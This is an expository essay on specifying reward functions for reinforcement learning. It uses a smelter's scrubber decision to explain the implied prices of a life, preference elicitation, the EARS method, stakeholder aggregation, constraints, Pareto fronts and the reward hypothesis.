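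Just before this proposal, Knox and colleagues tried to define three parts of a driving reward, and none of the definitions was satisfactory. For progress, they considered rewarding the car for the share of the route it covered. But this gives a taxi that always stops halfway the same score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, and they would much prefer the taxi that cancels. How much a passenger loses by getting out early also depends on the errand, since someone going to a chemist may need urgent medicine or only a snack.

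The reward function could account for lawbreaking through expected penalties, but these leave out the cost to the police and courts. A designer who adds that cost may already have counted part of it under collisions. Passengers could rate their experience at the end of each ride, but self-reports are biased and a survey after every trip is a nuisance. Repeat bookings may be better evidence. They would reflect events that collision records leave out, such as a car braking late but safely and frightening everyone inside.

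Expressing outcomes in money doesn't remove these obstacles. A price per unit helps only after somebody has found the right unit. Half a taxi ride, for example, isn't worth half the fare, because it doesn't get the passenger to the destination.

### Reading the price out of existing weights

Many designers never set a price and choose weights by trial and error. Their rewards contain prices all the same. Suppose that a reward function subtracts costs in thousands of dollars with a weight of 1, and deaths with a weight of 100:

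reward = −1 × (cost in thousands of dollars) − 100 × (deaths)

One death lowers the reward as much as 100 units of cost, or $100,000, which is the implied price of a death. A controller with this reward will choose an action that causes an extra death whenever that action saves more than $100,000, although the designer may have picked 100 because it looked like a heavy penalty. To match the US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million per death, the weight on deaths would have to be 14,200.

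Scaling makes the price harder to see. Designers often divide each quantity by its typical range before weighting it, as Chen and colleagues did for the wastewater plant. If a controller's costs vary by $50,000 and its expected deaths vary by 0.01, giving both scaled quantities a weight of 0.5 equates $50,000 with 0.01 deaths, which implies a price of $5 million per death. If the designer later tests the controller in a safer town, where expected deaths vary by only 0.001, and rescales but keeps the same weights, the implied price rises to $50 million.

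A reward without any term for money still implies exchange rates between the outcomes it scores. Knox and colleagues reprint the reward of LeTS-Drive, a system that learns to drive through crowds. The system loses 0.1 points for every tenth of a second on the road and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for hitting a pedestrian or a fixed obstacle, where v is the speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the collision penalty is 100,500 points, the same as for 100,500 seconds, or about 28 hours, of travel. If an hour of travel time is worth $30, the implied price of the collision is about $840. If one in ten such collisions killed someone, the expected deaths alone would be valued at $1.42 million per collision, using the department's figure.

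As Knox and colleagues record it, the reward for the driving simulator CARLA gives 1 point per metre of progress and multiplies collision damage, measured from 0 to 1, by −0.00002. The worst possible damage therefore cancels out only 0.02 millimetres of progress. The original designers can't have wanted this trade-off, but they may have measured damage in other units, or relied on the fact that a collision ends the run and with it any further reward. Either way, converting damage into distance takes a minute and shows where to start asking questions.

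### Objections to prices

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks and applies only to small risks. Someone who would accept $1,300 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death won't accept $13 million for certain death. Whether the value applies to the smelter depends on who breathes the smoke. A year of daily bypass causes an expected 0.73 deaths. Spread evenly over a town of 10,000, that is a risk of about 1 in 14,000 for each resident, similar to the risks in wage studies. If the same harm falls on 50 people living beside the fence, each faces a risk of about 1 in 70. The reward function subtracts the same amount in both cases, even though people ask for much more money per unit of risk when the risk is large. A designer who knows that the harm is concentrated should use a higher price or, as a later section discusses, a limit on the risk to any one person.

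Workers in the wage studies also agreed to their risk and received extra pay for it, while the people downwind of the smelter did neither. A survey can ask these residents how much they would pay for clean air, which assumes that the owners have a right to pollute it, or how much they would accept to put up with the smoke, which assumes that the air belongs to the residents. The second question usually produces a higher figure. Economists sometimes reply that a project is worthwhile if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. But this test doesn't require the winners to pay anything, and a controller that bypasses the scrubber doesn't compensate the residents.

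The measured value of a statistical life also depends on income. It is lower in poor countries than in rich ones because people with less money can pay less for safety. If the smelter were in a country where the figure is $1.3 million, the late deaths would count as $2,600 a day and the total harm would be about $4,600. The controller would then bypass the scrubber, although the same number of people would die.

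The common remedy is a single figure for everyone within a country, like the department's $14.2 million. This protects poor neighbourhoods as much as rich ones. Critics answer that a high uniform price can force poor people to buy more safety than they would choose, for example through higher bus fares. This objection is weak in the smelter's case because the owners pay for the scrubber, unless they recover the cost by cutting wages. A national figure also doesn't cover people across the border, so the designer has to decide openly whether a death abroad counts for less.

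The most basic objection to pricing is that some values can't be compared. The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. A small improvement to one option can reveal such cases. Suppose a resident can't say whether a clean lake or $1 million for the town's school is better. If the two were equal, another $100 would make the school money the better option. Most people still couldn't choose, which suggests that the lake has no exact price for them to discover.

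Defenders of pricing reply that every decision implies a price anyway. If the lake's damage is fixed at $2,000, running the scrubber makes sense on this accounting only if a death counts for at least about $9 million, and bypassing it only if a death counts for no more than that. A town that refuses to name a figure still makes a choice that falls on one side of this threshold. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't answer Raz. A town may run the scrubber because it promised its residents clean air, and then the $9 million figure doesn't explain why the town acted or show what it should do next.

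Using the same price for a life in different decisions can also save more lives with the same money. Running the scrubber all year costs $7.3 million and prevents 0.73 deaths. If crash barriers on the local roads prevent a death for every $3 million spent, the same money would prevent about 2.4 deaths there. A town that pays for the scrubber and turns down the barriers could save more lives by doing the reverse. But this assumes that the money saved on the scrubber would go to the barriers, and the smelter's owners are free to keep it.

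## Learning the weights from people's judgments

The prices in the previous section come from wages and surveys in other places. A designer can instead ask the people who will live with the decision, and they don't have to name a price. The designer shows them two bundles of outcomes, asks which they prefer, and works out which weights fit their answers. Researchers call this preference elicitation.

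Take only money and late deaths at the smelter. Suppose a resident compares running the scrubber throughout, which saves nothing and kills nobody, with three periods of bypass:

| Saving from bypass | Deaths from bypass | Resident's choice | Price of one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 2 | Run the scrubber | Above $10 million |
| $40 million | 2 | Bypass it | Below $20 million |
| $30 million | 2 | Run the scrubber | Above $15 million |

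After three answers, the resident's price lies between $15 million and $20 million. The designer could have stopped after the first question, which uses the smelter's real figures for 1,000 days of bypass, because any price above about $9 million keeps the scrubber running.

### Exact answers and noisy answers

This calculation assumes that people always choose the bundle with the higher return. The return G of a bundle is the weighted sum of its outcomes, and the noiseless model gives the probability that someone prefers bundle A to bundle B:

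P(A over B) = 1 if G(A) > G(B), and 0 if G(A) < G(B)

Each answer then rules out all the weights that would have produced the opposite answer, so a single mistake can rule out the right ones. If the resident's price is $17 million but she misreads the third question and chooses the bypass, the remaining range is $10 million to $15 million, and no later answer can restore $17 million.

The Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians, allows for mistakes:

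P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G(A) − G(B)))

When the returns are equal, each bundle has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one bundle's return is 2 units higher, its chance rises to 88%, and if it is 4 units higher, to 98%. A learning algorithm searches for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable.

Suppose $5 million counts as one unit of return. If the resident's price were $9 million, her three answers would have probabilities of 40%, 99% and 8%, or about 3% together. The best-fitting price is about $17.8 million, which gives 96%, 71% and 75%, or 51% together. A price of $9 million is still possible under the model, but it makes her answers about 15 times less likely than the best-fitting price does.

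The model assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the gap in return, which is doubtful when one bundle contains deaths and the other only money. Some people also choose the scrubber no matter how much money bypassing it would save. No finite price can represent their choices, so the fitted price depends mostly on the largest saving the designer asked about.

### Choosing the questions

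With two outcomes, the possible weights form a range of prices, and a good question splits that range near the middle. Shi and Knox extend this to any number of outcomes. Their method treats each set of weights as a point in space, so that every answer cuts the remaining region with a flat plane. It computes a centre of the region and builds a pair of bundles whose plane passes through it. Whichever bundle the person chooses, a large part of the region disappears. The number of questions grows no faster than

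n × log(nR/ε)

where n is the number of outcome variables, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error the designer will accept in the weights. This bound omits a constant factor, so it shows how the number of questions grows but not how many a designer needs. With four outcomes, R = 1, an error of 0.01 and logarithms to base 2, the expression comes to about 35. Ten times the precision raises it only to 48, while eight outcomes at the original precision raise it to 77.

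If the designer counts money in single dollars, one death weighs as much as millions of units of money, and an error of 0.01 in a weight is far larger than the whole weight on a dollar. Counting in millions of dollars avoids this problem.

Shi and Knox invent the bundles, so the designer can use round numbers and ask about events that nobody has recorded. They also see an advantage in the fact that answers can never contradict one another, because the method asks only questions that earlier answers left open. But this means the designer can't detect mistakes by looking for contradictions. Even someone who tossed a coin for every answer would end up with a consistent set of weights. A designer who uses the method with real people should therefore repeat some questions in different words, although this makes the interview longer.

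### Language models that write and answer the questions

The usual way to learn rewards from comparisons is to train a controller, show people what it does, collect their preferences, adjust the reward and train again. At the smelter, somebody would have to bypass the scrubber to produce examples for people to compare. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes EARS, a method that needs no examples from the real system or a simulator.

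EARS starts with a conversation between two copies of Gemini 3, Google's language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They receive a short description of the task and a list of what the controller can observe. They follow a fixed series of prompts to list possible objectives, drop those that nobody could measure and write a small program to calculate each of the rest. They also guess the lowest and highest total that each remaining objective might reach over a full run.

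EARS then makes up trajectories by drawing a random total for each feature from its guessed range. It pairs trajectories that differ in at most two features, in the hope that these are easier to judge, and picks the pair whose answer is most uncertain given the answers so far. In the noiseless version, this is the pair on which the weights not yet ruled out disagree most. In the Bradley-Terry version, ten small neural networks predict the answer, and EARS picks the pair on which their predictions differ most. The final reward is a weighted sum of the features.

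Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on three simulators that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) had used in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. Each came with two ready-made rewards, which served as the ground truth that EARS had to recover:

| Simulator | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules, with five levels of restrictions | Penalises critical cases, strict rules, changes of level, and tightening while infections are low | The same, without the penalty for tightening |
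| Insulin doses for a diabetes patient | Penalises unhealthy blood sugar, insulin use and death | Penalises the cost of insulin, the cost of low blood sugar, and death |
| Self-driving cars among other highway traffic | Rewards a target speed, safe gaps and gentle acceleration, and gives zero for a collision | Rewards the average speed of all vehicles |

"Ground truth" here means only the formula to be recovered, and some of the formulas are odd. In the first pandemic reward, tightening the rules once when nobody is infected carries the same penalty as having the entire population critically ill for one step. Neither pandemic reward has a penalty for deaths.

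The second insulin reward weighs the cost of treatment against the risk of death. It subtracts 0.32 for each unit of insulin, about 0.13 for every five minutes of low blood sugar, and 10 trillion for a death. If these are dollars, the penalty for a death is about 700,000 times the US Department of Transportation's figure, which practically amounts to a ban on death. The only trade-off at ordinary prices is between insulin and low blood sugar. High blood sugar carries no penalty unless it kills the patient during the run, even though it damages the eyes and kidneys over the years.

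The study scores each learned reward by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares how two reward functions rank the same trajectories. The coefficient is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used 500 simulated runs for this comparison and repeated the whole procedure three times.

In one experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues based the answers on the ground-truth formula, with random errors added. After 2,000 answers, EARS scored between 0.71 and 0.94 on the pandemic and insulin rewards, and 0.90 on average traffic speed. These scores are probably too high. The original formulas can't be applied to imagined totals, so they fitted a substitute to the correct ranking of the same 500 runs they later used for scoring. But the features from the first stage clearly helped. When EARS used the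 simulator's raw measurements instead, its score fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on the first insulin reward and from 0.94 to about zero on the second pandemic reward.

The other experiment is closer to practical use. Gemini read a description of the objectives, of the kind a careful person might write, and then answered the questions. For comparison, a language model received the same description and wrote a reward function directly. The table gives the scores for five of the six rewards:

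| Ground-truth reward | Written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, no penalty for tightening | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Insulin, health | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin, cost | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Traffic, speed and safety | 0.27 | About 0 |
| Traffic, average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The rise from 0.27 to 0.85 means the reward ranked about 93% of pairs of runs correctly instead of about 64%, ignoring ties. With only three repetitions, the 0.27 has a standard error of 0.29, so chance could explain a good part of the gain. A second comparison makes the gain more credible. It used a more detailed description that included the trade-offs between features, and the scores were 0.21 and 0.84, with less variation. On the sixth reward, the pandemic one with the penalty for tightening, EARS reached 0.32 with the detailed description.

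EARS did worse than direct writing on traffic speed and safety. The description called safety "the absolute baseline", but the formula weights unsafe gaps only a tenth as much as speed, so a model that followed the description literally would get the proportions wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because EARS reached only 0.20 with the detailed description, which stated the proportions.

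In this study, a formula or a language model answered every question in place of a person. A language model also played the stakeholder and wrote the descriptions from the ground-truth rewards. The results show that comparisons can recover a known formula and that a language model can often turn a description into usable weights, but not that those weights match what residents or patients want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave a study with people to future work and say it is an open question whether people can reason about imagined trajectories that may be physically impossible.

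EARS draws each total independently, so it can produce impossible trajectories, such as one that combines a severe epidemic with empty hospitals. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* describes an earlier approach that first uses recorded data to learn a model of how the system responds to actions, then uses that model to build its "what if?" questions. These questions should be more realistic, but unlike EARS, the approach needs recorded data.

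### Whether people can answer such questions

People's answers about deaths depend on details that a weighted sum ignores. In two studies in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997), people judged saving a fixed number of lives more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk overall. In a third, people said a medical treatment would have to save many more lives to deserve the same funding when the disease had more potential victims. Residents of the smelter's town might therefore judge two deaths differently depending on whether the designer mentions 20 other deaths from lung disease or 2,000.

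People's concern also grows more slowly than the number of deaths. Slovic, in *Valuing life* (2024), describes a "profound incoherence" in which people vigorously protect a single endangered life, but the same life loses its value to them when it is one of many. Dickert, Vastfjall and colleagues (2015), in *Scope insensitivity*, link such judgments to valuing lives by emotion.

The price then depends on the size of the question, as in the surveys about small risks and birds. If a resident would give up $10 million to prevent one death but only $100 million to prevent 100, no single weight in the noiseless model fits their answers to questions of both sizes. The Bradley-Terry model still produces a price, but that price depends on how many questions of each size the designer asked.

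Ideally, the designer would ask about a choice the size of the actual decision, but a single day at the smelter involves only 0.002 expected deaths, which nobody can picture. The designer could instead ask about one year of bypass ($7.3 million and 0.73 expected deaths) and also about ten years ($73 million and 7.3 expected deaths). The ratio of dollars to deaths is the same in both questions, so if a resident accepts one and refuses the other, neither answer alone is a sound basis for a weight.

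Wording alone can reverse a choice. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When it was described as leaving 400 people to die, only 22% chose it. A designer who writes "deaths prevented" in one questionnaire and "deaths caused" in another may therefore learn different reward weights from the same town's residents.

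People could also write the reward function themselves. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested this with fifteen people recruited online, most of whom had never taken an AI course. They watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They specified each behaviour both as a goal, by ticking the facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward function, by filling in a table of scores. A specification counted as correct if it led to the behaviour in the video.

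About 47% of the reward functions were correct, compared with 18% of the goals. Many participants had included facts that were only temporarily true, such as the robot holding the suitcase it later put down. When new videos made such changes clearer, five other participants got 67% of the reward functions and 73% of the goals right. In a third version, with 15 participants and only one task, both scores were 67%. Another 15 participants saw a finished specification and picked the matching behaviour from three videos. They were right 91% of the time for reward functions and 93% for goals.

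Participants found rewards harder to write than goals, and most of them preferred goals. Rewards took them 149 seconds on average, compared with 82 for goals, and they rated the effort at 12.7 for rewards and 9.4 for goals on a scale from 0 to 20.

These results count against the common belief that only experts can write reward functions, but Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The tasks were small and predictable, with six or seven facts each, and the participants knew which behaviour they had to produce. A resident weighing deaths against dollars has no video of the right answer. Even with a video, many different weights could produce the behaviour it shows.

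Some people may not have a settled preference until they have thought about the question. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a language model guides people through a conversation in which they criticise examples of a system's behaviour and work out what they want. A second language model then uses the conversation to judge new behaviour on that person's behalf. In studies with 30 participants, its judgments were 9–12% more accurate than those of a version without the reflection. The conversation can also steer people towards a particular view, so the designer should check whether differently worded conversations lead to the same weights.

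### When people disagree

Suppose the designer questions ten people about the smelter. Six, mostly owners and employees, answer as if a death counts as $4 million. The other four live downwind and answer as if it counts as $20 million. These prices lie on either side of the $9 million threshold, so the result depends on how the designer combines the answers:

| Method | Price of one death | Controller's choice |
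|---|---|---|
| Average the prices | $10.4 million | Run the scrubber |
| Take the middle price | $4 million | Bypass it |
| Average the deaths that each person equates with $1 million | $5.9 million | Bypass it |

The first and last methods both take a plain average of the same ten opinions. They differ only in whether the designer expresses each opinion as dollars per death or deaths per million dollars. Neither unit is more natural, so averaging the answers isn't a neutral procedure.

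Fitting one Bradley-Terry model to all the pooled comparisons has a different flaw. At any price between $4 million and $20 million, six of the ten people choose bypass, and all ten may be certain of their answers. Because the model has only one set of weights, it represents this split as frequent mistakes in choosing between two almost equally good options. More answers from the same people would make the estimate more precise without correcting this.

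*Democratizing Reward Design* (2024) warns that "averaging out" differences can produce systems that ignore the values of minorities. It recommends learning a separate reward function for each person before combining them. This works well for a personal assistant, which can follow its own user's reward, but the smelter has one chimney, so any decision about its emissions applies to the whole town. Separate rewards still let the designer see that the people who want the scrubber are the ones who breathe the smoke, which a pooled model hides.

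Similar conflicts arise when health workers direct a system in their own words. *PRIORITY2REWARD* (Verma, Nguyen and colleagues) presents a language model that turns health workers' stated priorities into rewards for distributing scarce resources. Favouring one group leaves less for others. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) points out that such changes can affect parts of the population very differently, and treats the choice of reward as a problem with several competing objectives. A health worker who asks for more visits to elderly patients may not know which patients will lose visits, so the designer should show her those losses before the new reward takes effect.

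## Adding objectives up, setting limits or keeping them apart

Weights are useful only if the designer intends to add the outcomes up. The smelter's designer could instead cap the deaths, give preventing deaths strict priority over saving money, or show the town several policies and let people choose. M is the money a policy saves in a year minus the damage to the lake, and D is the expected number of late deaths from that year's pollution. Each bypass day adds $18,000 to M and 0.002 to D. The immediate risk of death is too small to matter here.

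| Form | Rule |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise M − p × D, where p is the price of a death |
| Limit | Maximise M among the policies with D ≤ c |
| Strict priority | Minimise D, and use M only to break ties |
| Separate scores | Report M and D for each policy and let people choose |

The weighted sum is the easiest form to train a controller on. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that weighting the totals gives the same result as weighting each step and adding up, so the controller can receive one number a day and standard algorithms work. The form suits outcomes with market prices, as in their example of a mine that produces several minerals. At the smelter it gives an all-or-nothing policy, with the controller bypassing the scrubber every day if p is below $9 million and never if p is above that.

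A limit allows something in between. If the town accepts 0.2 late deaths a year, the controller may bypass the scrubber on 100 days. Such a problem is called a constrained Markov decision process. Limits can also protect individuals, which a single price per death doesn't do. Suppose nobody's yearly risk from the smelter may exceed 1 in 10,000. If the smoke spreads evenly over 10,000 residents, each bypass day adds 1 in 5 million to a person's risk, so this limit would allow a bypass every day. But if the smoke falls only on 50 people beside the fence, each bypass day adds 1 in 25,000, and the limit would allow only two a year.

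Below the limit, however, deaths do not reduce the reward. The controller would use up its 100 days even if each day saved only $10. A designer can prevent this by combining the limit with a price on deaths.

If health takes strict priority over money, the designer doesn't have to set an exchange rate between them. But every day the scrubber is bypassed adds some expected deaths, so the controller would run it even if that cost $1 billion a day. Money would matter only when options tied on expected deaths, which almost never happens when outcomes are measured finely. Designers can soften the rule by treating all death rates below some threshold as equal, which makes it much like a limit. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert report in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* that a system solved a toy problem called BreakableBottles faster with a cautious but flexible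 trade-off between safety and performance than with a safety threshold it had to reach first, though one toy problem is weak evidence about which works better in a factory.

Keeping the scores apart lets people see what is possible before they decide. Suppose the smelter can also run its scrubber at half power:

| Policy | Net saving per year | Expected late deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Run the scrubber every day | $0 | 0 |
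| Bypass it on 100 days | $1.8 million | 0.2 |
| Run it at half power all year | $1.5 million | 0.3 |
| Bypass it every day | $6.57 million | 0.73 |

Half power saves less money and causes more deaths than 100 days of bypass, so the town can drop it without agreeing on a price. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front.

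Roijers and colleagues describe two situations in which this is worth the extra computation. In one, the prices exist but keep changing, as when a transport operator has to buy pollution credits on an open market. The operator can compute a set of policies in advance and pick the best one each day. In the other, people can't state their weights, perhaps because a new train line would spoil a beautiful view or because a committee disagrees. Choosing among real alternatives is often easier than weighing hypothetical ones, which is what made the questionnaires in the previous section difficult. But the front can be very long. At the smelter, it includes every number of bypass days from 0 to 365, so somebody has to draw up a shortlist, and whoever does has a good deal of influence over the result.

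### Options that no weights select

Suppose two villages lie near the smelter, and three policies give them health scores of (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4), where higher is better. With a weight of w on the first village and 1 − w on the second, the policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so the third policy never scores highest, whatever the weights. But (4,4) is on the Pareto front, and many people would choose it because it doesn't leave either village with a score of 0.

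*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses this limitation to argue against relying on weighted sums. The limitation affects every option where the front curves inwards. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who prefers a site with a little of two minerals because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, although no pair of prices would make that site the best.

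A designer can instead toss a coin to choose between the first two policies. Each village then gets 5 on average, which is better than 4. Roijers and colleagues show that, in general, a designer can match or beat the average scores of any other policy by mixing policies that weighted sums can find.

If the decision repeats, the controller can favour the villages on alternate days instead of tossing a coin. The village favoured second loses a little if later days count for less, but alternating is still better than (4,4) for both villages as long as the daily discount factor is above two thirds.

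The objection to weighted sums therefore applies only when each single outcome has to be balanced. For example, if the town decides once where to build a chimney that will stand for 40 years, a coin toss that is fair on average still leaves one village with the pollution for all that time. Roijers and colleagues mention medical treatment as another case in which tossing a coin may be inappropriate.

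### Average results and single results

The disagreement about the coin comes down to the order of two calculations. Suppose people judge a result by the worse-off village, so that its utility, the number expressing how good it is, equals the lower of the two scores. A designer can average the scores and then take the utility, or take the utility of each result and then average:

| Policy | Utility of the average | Average of the utilities |
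|---|---|---|
| (4,4) every time | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between (10,0) and (0,10) | 5 | 0 |

Taking the utility of the average outcome suits a coin toss that is repeated every day, if good and bad days even out in people's health, while averaging the utilities of the outcomes suits a single toss with lasting consequences. The two calculations always give the same result for a plain weighted sum, so a designer who uses a weighted sum never has to choose between them.

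A similar problem arises within one run. Roijers and colleagues use a function that penalises the distance from an ideal result of (3,3). Two steps that yield (0,3) and (3,0) add up to that ideal, so the total receives no penalty. Applying the function to each step and then adding the results gives a score of −3.03, because each step misses the ideal on one objective.

When only the lower of two totals counts, the best action may depend on what has already happened. Suppose the controller can add either (4,4) or (0,5). If the totals so far are (3,3), it should add (4,4), which makes the lower total 7 instead of 3. If they are (5,0), it should add (0,5), which makes the lower total 5 instead of 4. The controller can learn this only if the designer includes the running totals in the state, which gives it many more situations to learn about.

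The question of risk arises even when deaths are the only objective. One plant might cause exactly one death every year, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills 1,000 people. Both have one expected death a year, so they get the same score in a weighted sum.

A designer who thinks disasters are especially bad might square the number of deaths in each year. The first plant then scores 1 and the second 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000. But this designer would also accept 31 certain deaths a year to remove a risk that causes one death a year on average. Taking the square root instead lowers the second plant's score to about 0.03, while the first still scores 1. The square root is closer to the judgments Slovic describes, in which concern grows more slowly than the number of deaths, so a utility fitted to those judgments could favour the plant that might explode.

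If the same people are exposed to both risks, each person's chance of dying is the same with either one, which is a good reason to count expected deaths equally. An explosion may also kill whole families or the staff of the only hospital. A designer can list those harms as outcomes and weigh them, instead of leaving them implicit in the shape of a curve.

### The price inside a limit

A limit on expected deaths implies a price for a life, even if the designer set the limit to avoid choosing one. Suppose the smelter's limit rose by one expected death, spread over several years. The controller could then bypass the scrubber on 500 more days, each worth $18,000, and the smelter would gain $9 million. The limit therefore makes the owners give up $9 million for each death it prevents, a figure economists call a shadow price.

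Training methods for constrained problems often use this price directly. They maximise

M − λ × (D − c)

where c is the limit and λ (lambda) is a price per death that the algorithm adjusts. If the current policy causes more deaths than the limit allows, the algorithm raises λ, and if there is room to spare, it lowers λ, though never below zero. The designer chooses c, and training produces the price.

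When every day is the same, the implied price of a death is $9 million for any limit between 0 and 0.73 deaths. When days differ, the controller uses the most profitable ones first, and the price depends on the most profitable day it has to give up. If that day would have brought in $32,000, the price is $32,000 / 0.002 = $16 million. Under a looser limit, the most profitable day given up might have brought in only $10,000, which implies a price of $5 million.

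This matters for a regulator who sets the same limit for several plants. Suppose the implied price is $16 million at one smelter and $5 million at another. Letting the first bypass its scrubber on one more day and the second on one fewer would save $22,000 without changing the expected number of deaths. It would also move risk from one town to another, which the regulator may have good reasons to refuse. By calculating the implied prices, the regulator can at least see how much refusing would cost.

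### When one number is enough

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed what researchers call the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, prove which preferences fit this description. Under their reading of the hypothesis, a reward function that depends only on the latest step exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

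| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Being unable to compare a clean lake with money for a school |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third option to both A and B doesn't change their order | A limit on expected deaths |
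| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Strict priority for preventing deaths |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | Wanting today's choice to be the opposite of yesterday's |

The first four come from the economist Oskar Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann. They guarantee a single utility for every complete history. With the fifth, a designer can divide that utility into steps:

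value of a step and its future = reward for the step + γ × value of the future

The discount factor γ may differ from step to step.

Bowling and colleagues use a small abstract example to show why a limit breaks independence, and the smelter can illustrate the same point. A limit of 0.2 expected deaths allows 100 days of bypass but not 200, so the 100-day plan is better. If a coin toss instead decides whether the smelter follows its plan or runs the scrubber all year, the 100-day plan saves $0.9 million on average and causes 0.1 expected deaths, while the 200-day plan saves $1.8 million and causes 0.2. Both now meet the limit, so the 200-day plan is better.

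A limit on the average over all possible runs can allow a coin toss between a plan that breaks the limit and one that stays well within it. Few towns would want this. The designer can prevent it by applying the limit to each year's result after the toss. Anyone who sets a limit should therefore state whether it covers the average or each run.

Penalising risk can violate the fifth condition. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, a system first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If the designer penalises variation in the total heavily enough, the best choice is the opposite of the first number, because the total is then always 1. A system that doesn't remember the first number can't reliably do this. Including that number in the state solves the problem, as the running totals did above.

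In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) look for tasks that can't be expressed with a Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the latest step. In one example, a robot on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

Fairness can create the same difficulty. Suppose a controller decides about the north village on odd days and the south village on even days, and people will accept either clean air for both or smoke for both, but not unequal treatment. If the two equal policies are to be best, then

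north clean + south clean = north smoke + south smoke = the highest possible reward

The two unequal policies use the same four rewards, paired differently, so together they also earn twice the highest possible reward. Neither policy can earn more than the highest possible reward, so each must earn exactly that. Therefore, no set of four rewards makes only the equal policies best. The designer can fix this by recording in the state how the controller treated the other village.

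Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding a suitable reward function, or determining that none exists, when the designer has a complete model of a finite environment. They also drew tasks at random in environments with a few states, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks could not be expressed as a reward function. They prove that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. Copying a reward function from one smelter to another can therefore fail even if both towns want the same thing.

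The broader dispute began with the 2021 paper "Reward is enough" by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, which proposes that maximising a reward could produce intelligence and all its abilities. They wrote that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk, and they treated multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single number is the special case, since a list of rewards can have just one entry. They also object that one number can't represent the strict priority of one objective over another. Singh and Precup also co-wrote the paper by Abel and colleagues on tasks that Markov rewards can't express.

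Vamplew and colleagues' practical arguments are stronger than the claim that single rewards can't produce intelligence. People rarely get a reward right the first time, and their priorities change. Vamplew and colleagues propose that a system learn good policies for many possible trade-offs. People then select one, review its results and adjust their choice. If a court later raises the price of a death, the smelter's owners can pick another policy from the set without retraining the system. After an accident, they can also see which trade-off led to it.

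A reader of the essay by Smith and colleagues asked whether their approach is just single-objective learning with a more complicated objective, because any rule that turns several scores into one choice can itself serve as the objective. The reader still saw separate scores as useful because people can inspect them and can change the rule while the system is running. Neither advantage depends on the theorems. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that more objectives can combine in many more ways, which may make behaviour harder to predict, and that nobody has a general method for putting the objectives on suitable scales.

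No form of objective is clearly best for every purpose. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating what a system should do, including multi-objective rewards and logical formulas. The most expressive are probably too hard to optimise in general, and many of the others can each express something that competing ones can't.

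### Components that vary more than others

In a weighted sum, a component's influence on training depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight, because a learning algorithm responds to differences in reward. Suppose a safety score has a weight of 0.9 but varies only between 0.99 and 1, while a profit score has a weight of 0.1 and varies between 0 and 1. Safety can change the reward by 0.009 and profit by 0.1, so profit has about 11 times the influence. This is correct if the policies really are almost equally safe, but not if the safety score is badly scaled.

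The problem has become pressing for language models, which developers now often train on several rewards at once, such as one for correct answers and one for short answers. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the group's rewards vary. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer.

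*MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO can improve one objective at the expense of the others if developers add several rewards together first. The paper instead rescales each reward according to its variance, so that all contribute evenly. It reports better results than GRPO on machine translation, instruction following and a simple choice problem.

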